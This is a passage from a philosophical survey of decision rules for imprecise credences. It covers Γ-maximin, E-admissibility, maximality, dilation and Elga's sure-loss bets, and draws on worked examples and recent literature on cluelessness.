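The credal set in the coin example has this form, with a best guess of about 0.483 for heads, ε equal to 0.42, and no restriction on q. The chance of heads therefore runs from 0.28 to 0.70. An option's lower expectation is 0.58 times its expected utility under the best guess plus 0.42 times its worst payoff. For option 3 this is 0.58 × 2.483 + 0.42 × 2, or 2.28 as before. Γ-maximin thus ranks options as if there were a 42% chance that the worst state for each option would obtain.

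A robust Bayesian first checks whether the best decision changes across the class of priors. If the same decision is best, or nearly best, under every prior, they don't need a special rule. Otherwise, they look for more data or think harder about which priors belong in the class. In the coin example, the best option changes, but evidence that p lies between 0.4 and 2/3 would be enough to settle on option 3. Berger and later surveys treat Γ-minimax as a fallback for when the statistician can't narrow the class any further. One worry is that the Γ-minimax decision may depend on a prior that was included for convenience and that nobody finds plausible.

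Statisticians can apply Γ-minimax before they see the data, to choose a plan for responding to any observation, or afterwards, to choose an act. The two methods agree when there is a single prior but can disagree when there is a set of priors. The best-known argument against Γ-maximin depends on such disagreements.

### Paying to avoid free information

Seidenfeld (2004), in *A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets*, compares Γ-maximin with E-admissibility in a two-stage choice. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent can buy a ticket whose payoff depends on E and on an independent flip of a fair coin. The ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E doesn't happen. Before the flip, the ticket is worth exactly 0.5, whatever the probability of E.

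The agent can take one of two courses:

1. Buy the ticket now for 0.40, for an expected gain of 0.10.
2. Watch the flip for free, then either buy the ticket for 0.35 or accept a sure 0.05.

The second course offers a lower price and more information. If the coin lands heads, the ticket becomes a bet on E, worth between 0.25 and 0.75, so buying it for 0.35 yields an expected gain between −0.10 and 0.40. Γ-maximin compares options by their lowest expected gain, so it favors the sure 0.05 over buying the ticket. If the coin lands tails, the ticket becomes a bet against E with the same range, and Γ-maximin again favors the 0.05. An agent who foresees this values the second course at 0.05, so they choose the first and pay an extra 0.05 for the ticket to avoid seeing the coin.

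The flip makes the ticket's value less certain however it lands, an effect called dilation. Someone with a single probability for E would never avoid the flip. If that probability is 0.5, they buy the ticket after either result and expect to gain 0.15. If it is 0.25, they take the sure 0.05 after heads and buy after tails, where they expect to gain 0.40, for an average of 0.225. The second course is worth at least 0.15 at every probability in the range, so its value under E-admissibility is 0.15 or more.

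But Seidenfeld finds that E-admissibility respects the value of free information only with a suitable tie-breaker. A tie-breaker is needed because E-admissibility allows the sure 0.05 both after heads, where it is best if the probability of E is below 0.40, and after tails, where it is best if that probability is above 0.60. An agent who would take it both times has a plan worth only 0.05, even though no probability makes that plan best.

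Levi's own tie-breaker doesn't rule out the bad plan. Bradley reports that Levi would use Γ-maximin to choose among the E-admissible options, which here means taking the 0.05 after either result. Picking one probability from the credal set and using it after both heads and tails does rule it out. So the example counts against Γ-maximin, which requires the bad plan, but E-admissibility without a tie-breaker also permits it.

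### Three replies for Γ-maximin

One reply is to judge whole plans in advance. Buying the ticket after either result is a plan with an expected gain of exactly 0.15, so Γ-maximin ranks it above the first course. Seidenfeld stresses in his tutorial that, for imprecise credences, choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step are generally different problems. Siniscalchi adds that information never hurts an agent who can commit to any plan, since one available plan is to ignore it. However, once the coin has landed, following the plan means buying a ticket that Γ-maximin rejects. This reply therefore works only for agents who can bind themselves or who stick to plans they would no longer choose.

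Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to restrict the credal set instead. Their condition, rectangularity, covers an agent who will learn which of several events has happened. If we combine the probabilities that one function in the set gives to those events with the probabilities conditional on each event from any other functions in the set, the result must also belong to the set. A Γ-maximin agent who updates each function by conditioning then has no reason to abandon the plan that was best at the outset.

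In Seidenfeld's example, a rectangular set must include a function on which E has probability 0.25 given heads and 0.75 given tails. The ticket's lower expectation before the flip is then 0.25, and buying it for 0.40 looks like a loss of 0.15. The agent now prefers to watch the coin, but to get this result they had to give up the judgment, included in the description of the case, that the coin has nothing to do with E.

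Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that Ellsberg's urn has the same problem. Suppose the agent will learn only whether the ball is yellow. One function in the set gives black 1/3 and yellow 2/3, and another gives black 1/3 and red 2/3. On the first, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 1/3. On the second, the chance that it's black given that it isn't yellow is also 1/3. Combining these gives black a probability of 1/9, even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are black. They object that a theory of rational choice should cover ordinary information like this, not only information that causes it no trouble.

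The third reply is that there's nothing wrong with avoiding the information. This was a main issue in a 2009 exchange that began with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They count a choice as rational if the agent wouldn't regret it after someone explained what it involves, and they think Ellsberg's choices fail this test when decisions come in stages.

One of their examples involves sunk costs. Using the same urn, the agent can pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on black or red for a prize of 10. If they pay, the best plan is to bet on red, which has a lower expectation of 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. This is better than the best plan without paying, which is to bet on black for 3.33, so the agent should pay. If they stick to their plans, they will bet on red after paying, but if the fee had been above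 3.33 they would have declined it and bet on black. Their bet therefore depends on the fee, even though any fee has already been paid by the time they bet and they have learned the same thing about the ball in both cases.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff defend this kind of consistency by letting the agent drop probability functions that would upset the plan. Here the agent who has paid drops every function that gives red a probability below 1/6. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs then depend on payoffs the agent can no longer receive. Siniscalchi shares some of this concern, because two agents with the same evidence could end up with different amounts of uncertainty.

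Siniscalchi replies that a theory that allows the full range of attitudes to unknown chances must, at least in some cases, give up either sticking to plans or ignoring what can no longer happen. He would give up the first and have agents foresee their own later choices. Such an agent may decline free information without disliking it, because they value commitment more. Similarly, someone may prefer an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 without liking risk.

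Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker can reasonably throw away their cigarettes to resist a later urge. But they think an agent who foresees trouble from their way of handling uncertainty can just change it. Siniscalchi answers that if the agent has already reflected and kept these preferences, the critics are only expressing their own taste. He is right that the preferences aren't contradictory. Still, in Seidenfeld's example the agent pays 0.05 to stop their future self from applying the rule they endorse now, which seems a good reason to doubt the rule.

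### Giving up the ranking instead

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave theories with incomplete preferences out of their criticism. Nehring thinks these theories are the better response to thin evidence, because when the evidence doesn't settle which of two options is better, it is natural to give up the complete ranking. Nehring also points out that most arguments against independence would justify violating it even when all the chances are known. Someone who accepts independence for known chances needs a special reason to drop it for unknown ones.

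Nehring raises a difficulty for this position, though. Since the agent has to choose something, it is unclear why she shouldn't complete the ranking, even arbitrarily. He answers that some choices from a menu are less arbitrary than others. He proposes that a rule should treat interchangeable states alike and permit any mixture of the options it permits.

Suppose the agent knows nothing about which of three states is actual and can choose mixtures of the available options. The first menu contains a sure 0 and three gambles, (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3). If the rule permitted one gamble, it would have to permit all three and also their equal mixture, which loses 1/3 in every state. So the rule selects the sure 0.

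The second menu contains the sure 0, (3, −2, −2) and (5, −5, −5). Independence implies that subtracting the same payoffs from every option makes no difference. Subtracting (3, −2, −2) leaves (−3, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3). Each option pays the same in the last two states, so the agent can treat them as one state, giving (−3, 2), (0, 0) and (2, −3). The first and third options are mirror images, and their equal mixture loses 0.5 in either state. The rule selects (0, 0), which was originally (3, −2, −2).

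The agent thus takes the sure 0 over (3, −2, −2) from the first menu, but (3, −2, −2) over the sure 0 from the second. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this reversal only by permitting both options from both menus. Nehring accepts the reversal because he thinks the rule identifies the option that the agent can best defend choosing from a particular menu, rather than measuring how good an option is. If the agent gives up independence to keep choices consistent across menus, Nehring's other requirements lead to a refined version of Γ-maximin, which he calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity.

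## When a rule leaves several options open, may you pick any of them?

In the coin example, E-admissibility allows three options and maximality allows four. Bradley distinguishes two ways to interpret this. On the strong reading, the rule endorses every option it allows, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak reading, the rule only advises against the options it rejects. Similarly, when a vegetarian crosses the meat dishes off a menu, the remaining dishes may not all be equally good or worth ordering.

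Bradley suspects that no rule for imprecise credences can support the strong reading, and his example of bets on a coin of unknown bias shows why. As we saw, maximality and E-admissibility allow a £1 bet on ten heads in a row plus a sure penny, even when a £1 bet on heads in a single toss is available. The ten-toss bet with the penny has the higher expected value only if the chance of heads is below about 0.01 or above about 0.9989. If the chance is 0.77, it is worth about 8p and the single-toss bet is worth 77p. Γ-maximin even requires the ten-toss bet, because its lower expectation is a penny and the single-toss bet's is zero.

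Bradley mentions one rule, minimax regret, that excludes the ten-toss bet. An option's regret at p is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available option at p. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The single-toss bet's largest regret is one penny, and the ten-toss bet's is about 69 pence.

But minimax regret breaks contraction consistency. From the six options in the coin example, it selects option 5, whose largest regret is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for option 3. If only those two are available, the largest regret is 0.35 for option 5 and 0.07 for option 3, so it selects option 3. Bradley finds that it also breaks union consistency. In his example, two opposite bets each win £10 or lose £5. Someone following the rule takes either bet when it is offered alone, but declines both when they are offered together.

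### Two bets that together win for certain

In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga challenges defenders of imprecise credences to explain how such credences should guide action, and argues that no acceptable explanation exists. In his main example, an agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a proposition H with probability h.

| Choice | If H | If not H | Expected utility |
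| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet against H | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25h |
| Bet on H | 15 | −10 | 25h − 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, and their opinion about H doesn't change. Someone with a single probability h for H takes at least one bet, since the bet against H is worth taking if h is below 0.6 and the bet on H if h is above 0.4. But if the credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet's expected value ranges from −5 to 10, so E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow the agent to refuse the first bet and later the second. The agent then ends up with nothing, although taking both would have paid 5 for certain. Elga finds this irrational and concludes that credences should be precise.

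If the agent could choose among the four rows of the table at once, every rule would reject taking neither bet, because taking both is worth 5 at every h and taking neither is worth 0. The problem arises because the agent makes the two decisions separately.

Γ-maximin's requirements depend on whether the agent looks ahead. Each bet on its own has a lower expectation of −5, so an agent who considers only the current bet must refuse both. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, points out that this makes Γ-maximin look worse than E-admissibility and maximality, which permit the refusals but don't require them.

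Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, considers an agent who does look ahead. If this agent refuses the bet against H, they foresee also refusing the bet on H and getting 0. If they take the bet against H, they foresee also taking the bet on H, because this replaces a lower expectation of −5 with a sure 5. Γ-maximin therefore requires them to take both. Chandler proves that a Γ-maximin agent takes at least one bet, whatever the range of h, if they know their own credal set and are certain that they will remember their first choice, keep the same opinion about H and choose rationally later.

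Chandler leaves open whether the same is true of Γ-maximax, but a short argument shows that it is. If h can be above 0.4, an agent who has refused the bet against H will take the bet on H. If h can't be above 0.4, refusing the bet against H is worth at most 0, while taking it has an upper expectation of at least 5, so the agent will take it.

The three permissive rules allow an agent to refuse both bets even if the agent knows in advance that the second will be offered. If the agent expects to make the same decision about the second bet whether or not they take the first, taking the first bet, against H, changes their expected utility by 15 − 25h. This is −5 when h is 0.8, so refusing is best at that value. When the second bet, on H, is offered, refusing it is best if h is 0.2.

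Pettigrew lists several defenses of the permissive rules. One is that a loss spread over different times needn't show that the agent is irrational, because rationality governs only what an agent believes and wants at a single moment. Another, which he credits to Seidenfeld, is that permitting a sure loss is less serious than requiring one. This fits the weak reading, on which allowing each refusal doesn't amount to endorsing both together. But an agent who has refused the first bet still needs a reason not to refuse the second, and the permissive rules don't provide one.

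Refusing the bet against H makes sense only if h, the probability of H, is at least 0.6, and refusing the bet on H makes sense only if h is at most 0.4. No single value meets both conditions, so an agent who uses the same value of h for both decisions will take at least one of the bets.

### Levi's tie-breaker

Levi instead narrows the choice by selecting the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation. In the coin example, this leaves only option 3. It also helps with Elga's bets when h runs from 0.2 to 0.8, because an agent who looks ahead then makes the same choices as under Γ-maximin and takes both bets.

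However, Levi's rule also breaks contraction consistency, as Bradley reports from Seidenfeld's work. Suppose the chance of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If all three options are available, the sure 0.4 is not E-admissible, because whatever the chance of heads, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5. The two bets have the same lower expectation, so Levi's rule allows either. If the bet on tails is withdrawn, the sure 0.4 becomes E-admissible, since it is better than the bet on heads when the chance of heads is below 0.4. The tie-breaker then selects the sure 0.4 and rejects the bet on heads, which Levi's rule allowed when all three options were available.

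The same thing happens with options 3 and 5 in the coin example. Levi's rule selects option 3 from the full menu but option 5 from the pair, while minimax regret does the reverse.

Levi can explain the switch, because the bet on tails gives the agent a new reason to reject the sure 0.4. But an agent who cares enough about the worst case to give up the bet on heads for a sure 0.4 now has to accept a bet whose lowest expected value is 0.25, even though the sure 0.4 is still available. The agent can avoid this if they can toss a fair coin to decide between the bets. That mixture has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the chance of heads, and Levi's rule would select it.

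### Why picking at random can be wrong

An agent whose rule allows several options might choose among them at random. In the coin example, E-admissibility and maximality both allow options 1 and 2. Suppose the agent tosses a separate, fair coin to decide between them. The expected utility is then ½ × 4p + ½ × (4 − 4p), which is 2 at every p. Option 3 is worth at least 2.28, so both rules reject this way of choosing, although they allow either option it could lead to.

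In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) study a more general version of this problem, in which the agent doesn't yet know which decision they will face. The agent has to adopt a picking strategy, which specifies what to choose in each possible decision, as when writing instructions for a stockbroker. A strategy's utility is the utility of whatever it picks in the decision that comes up. The agent can then apply a decision rule to the strategies and check whether the rule permits the strategies that follow it.

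Expected utility theory passes this test. If the state of the world is independent of which decision comes up, a strategy's expected utility at p is the average expected utility of its picks across the possible decisions. The agent maximises this average by maximising expected utility at p in each decision.

Γ-maximin can reject the only strategy that follows its own recommendations. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of Ellsberg's two choices, with £1 added to the bet that people usually avoid in each. Γ-maximin still requires the usual choice in both cases. But whichever colour is drawn, making the usual choices pays £5 on average and making the opposite choices pays £6, so Γ-maximin favours the opposite choices when the agent compares whole strategies in advance.

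E-admissibility and maximality always approve of at least one strategy that follows them in each choice, at least if the credal set over states and decisions includes a function that treats the two as independent. But they can reject other strategies that follow them. Suppose an agent will be offered only one of Elga's bets, with an equal chance of each. Both rules allow the agent to refuse whichever bet is offered. But a strategy of always refusing is worth 0, while a strategy of always accepting is worth 2.5 on average whether or not H is true, so both rules reject the strategy of always refusing. This problem doesn't involve a series of losses over time, so replying that rationality only concerns a single moment doesn't solve it.

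Suppose every function in the credal set treats the state as independent of which decision comes up. Pettigrew and his co-authors prove that E-admissibility then permits a strategy only if, for some single p in the set, the strategy is certain to maximise expected utility. The agent may use p = 0.3 in every decision or p = 0.6 in every decision, but often may not use 0.3 in some decisions and 0.6 in others.

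Maximality yields the same result only under stronger assumptions. The agent must have precise probabilities for the decisions they might face, and must be certain, for each p, that the decision they face will have only one best option. Then any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility for any one p does worse on average, in every state, than some strategy that does. Without these assumptions, maximality may permit every strategy, as it does in the Ellsberg case if the agent is 90% sure which of the two choices is coming.

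Picking at random usually fails because it doesn't follow any single p. In Pettigrew's example, a bet pays £10 if a tennis player wins her match. The agent's probabilities for a win run from 0.3 to 0.7, and the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. At prices between £3 and £7, E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent to buy or refuse. If the agent tosses a fair coin at these prices, they buy half the time and pay £5 on average. If they instead buy only when the price is below £5, they still buy half the time but pay £4 on average. This saves an average of £1 on a fifth of all offers, or £0.20 per offer, whatever the player's chance of winning.

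Pettigrew and colleagues extend the point to agents who don't randomise but are unsure what they will pick and assign a precise probability to picking each allowed option. They also consider agents for whom these probabilities are imprecise. Maximality may then escape the objection, because some more definite strategy can be better on every function in the credal set, but which one is better can vary between functions. It is hard to see how anyone would carry out an imprecise strategy, though. Gathering more evidence or consulting an expert doesn't avoid the problem either, since these should have been among the options from the start.

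These results leave E-admissibility close to the view that rational agents have precise credences but may choose among several. Pettigrew and colleagues think a difference remains. Even if an agent with imprecise credences picks as though they had a single probability, they can find two options incomparable, so that a small bonus for one doesn't make them prefer it. Pettigrew and colleagues also acknowledge that coordination may not matter when the agent will face only one of the decisions. It clearly matters to someone writing instructions for a stockbroker, but someone who already knows which decision they face has much less reason to care what they would have done in another. They can pick any allowed option without violating E-admissibility or maximality in that decision.

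### Does maximality allow too much?

Andreas Mogensen has argued that, given deep uncertainty about the distant future, maximality permits donors to give either to a charity that protects children from malaria or to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The first seems to do far more good in the near term. But both gifts also have indirect effects over centuries, which may be much larger and which nobody can estimate well. If the donor's credal set reflects this uncertainty, each gift has the higher expected value under some function in the set, so maximality permits either.

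Maximality was also criticised during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event in August 2026 about whether anyone can know which actions are best for the world overall. One complaint is that the most extreme probabilities determine which options maximality allows. Suppose an agent thinks the chance that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction is between 0.45 and 0.65. The agent can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. Supporting it is best at 0.65 and opposing it is best at 0.45, so maximality allows all three options, as it would if the range were 0.01 to 0.99. More of the range favours supporting a pause than opposing it, but this seems to make no difference.

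The range of credences does matter once the options have other benefits. Suppose supporting the pause is worth 1 if it reduces the risk and −1 if it doesn't, opposing it has the reverse values, and doing nothing is worth 0. With the narrower range, maximality requires supporting the pause if doing so brings a further benefit above 0.2, but requires opposing it only if that brings a further benefit above 0.6. With the wider range, either option would need a further benefit above 1.96. Credences between the two ends of the range still make no difference, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of extreme points.

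Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that adding one function to the credal set can abruptly change maximality's verdict. In the coin example, option 3 is better than option 5 whenever p is above 0.35. Maximality therefore rejects option 5 if the set runs from 0.36 to 0.70, but allows it if the set starts at 0.34, where option 5 is ahead of option 3 by 0.01. Few people could defend choosing one of these starting points over the other.

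Vinding suggests comparing options by degree, for instance by the midpoints of their ranges. Ranking by midpoint is the Hurwicz rule with α = ½, so it violates independence. Jesse Clifton makes this objection in a report by Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*). Vinding replies that the ranking can reverse only where maximality gives no ranking, and considers this less of a problem than maximality's abrupt changes.

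Mogensen and David Thorstad examine another alternative, robust satisficing, which favours options that do well enough under enough of the probability functions. If 2.25 is good enough in the coin example, options 3 and 5 reach it at every p, while options 1 and 2 each fall short for more than half the range. If the standard is 2.5, option 3 reaches it for 48% of the range, option 2 for 23% and option 1 for 18%, and option 5 never does.

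These percentages give equal weight to equal stretches of p, which the credal set doesn't justify. Someone who can say how much weight each function deserves could also use those weights to average the functions into a single probability function, then maximise expected utility with it. A commenter on Vinding's essay argues similarly, in defence of maximality, that if each function is just one acceptable way to represent the evidence, we can't judge how good an option is by counting the functions that favour it.

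In his winning essay for the competition, Elliott Thornley makes the same objection as Levi, that maximality can allow options that aren't best under any function. He proposes excluding such options where the agent can identify them, and choosing one that is uniquely best under some function. Clifton doubts that being uniquely best under some function is much of a recommendation. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause is better.

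Neither the charity case nor the ten-toss bet is a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality, because each involves only two options, and the two rules agree in such cases. The problem with the ten-toss bet seems to be the credal set. Most people who dismiss that bet probably don't believe the coin might land heads less than once in a hundred tosses, or almost every time. If they are sure the chance of heads is between 0.02 and 0.99, the single-toss bet is better at every value in the set, and both rules reject the ten-toss bet.

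The donor can't narrow their credal set so easily, because they may have no evidence that rules out either view of the distant future. If they still think that most of the plausible futures favour the malaria charity, they are giving some credence functions more weight than others, which a bare set doesn't represent. If they have no such weights, expected value doesn't settle the choice, as maximality implies. On the weak reading, the donor can still have other reasons to give to the malaria charity, such as a special concern for the children it would save now.
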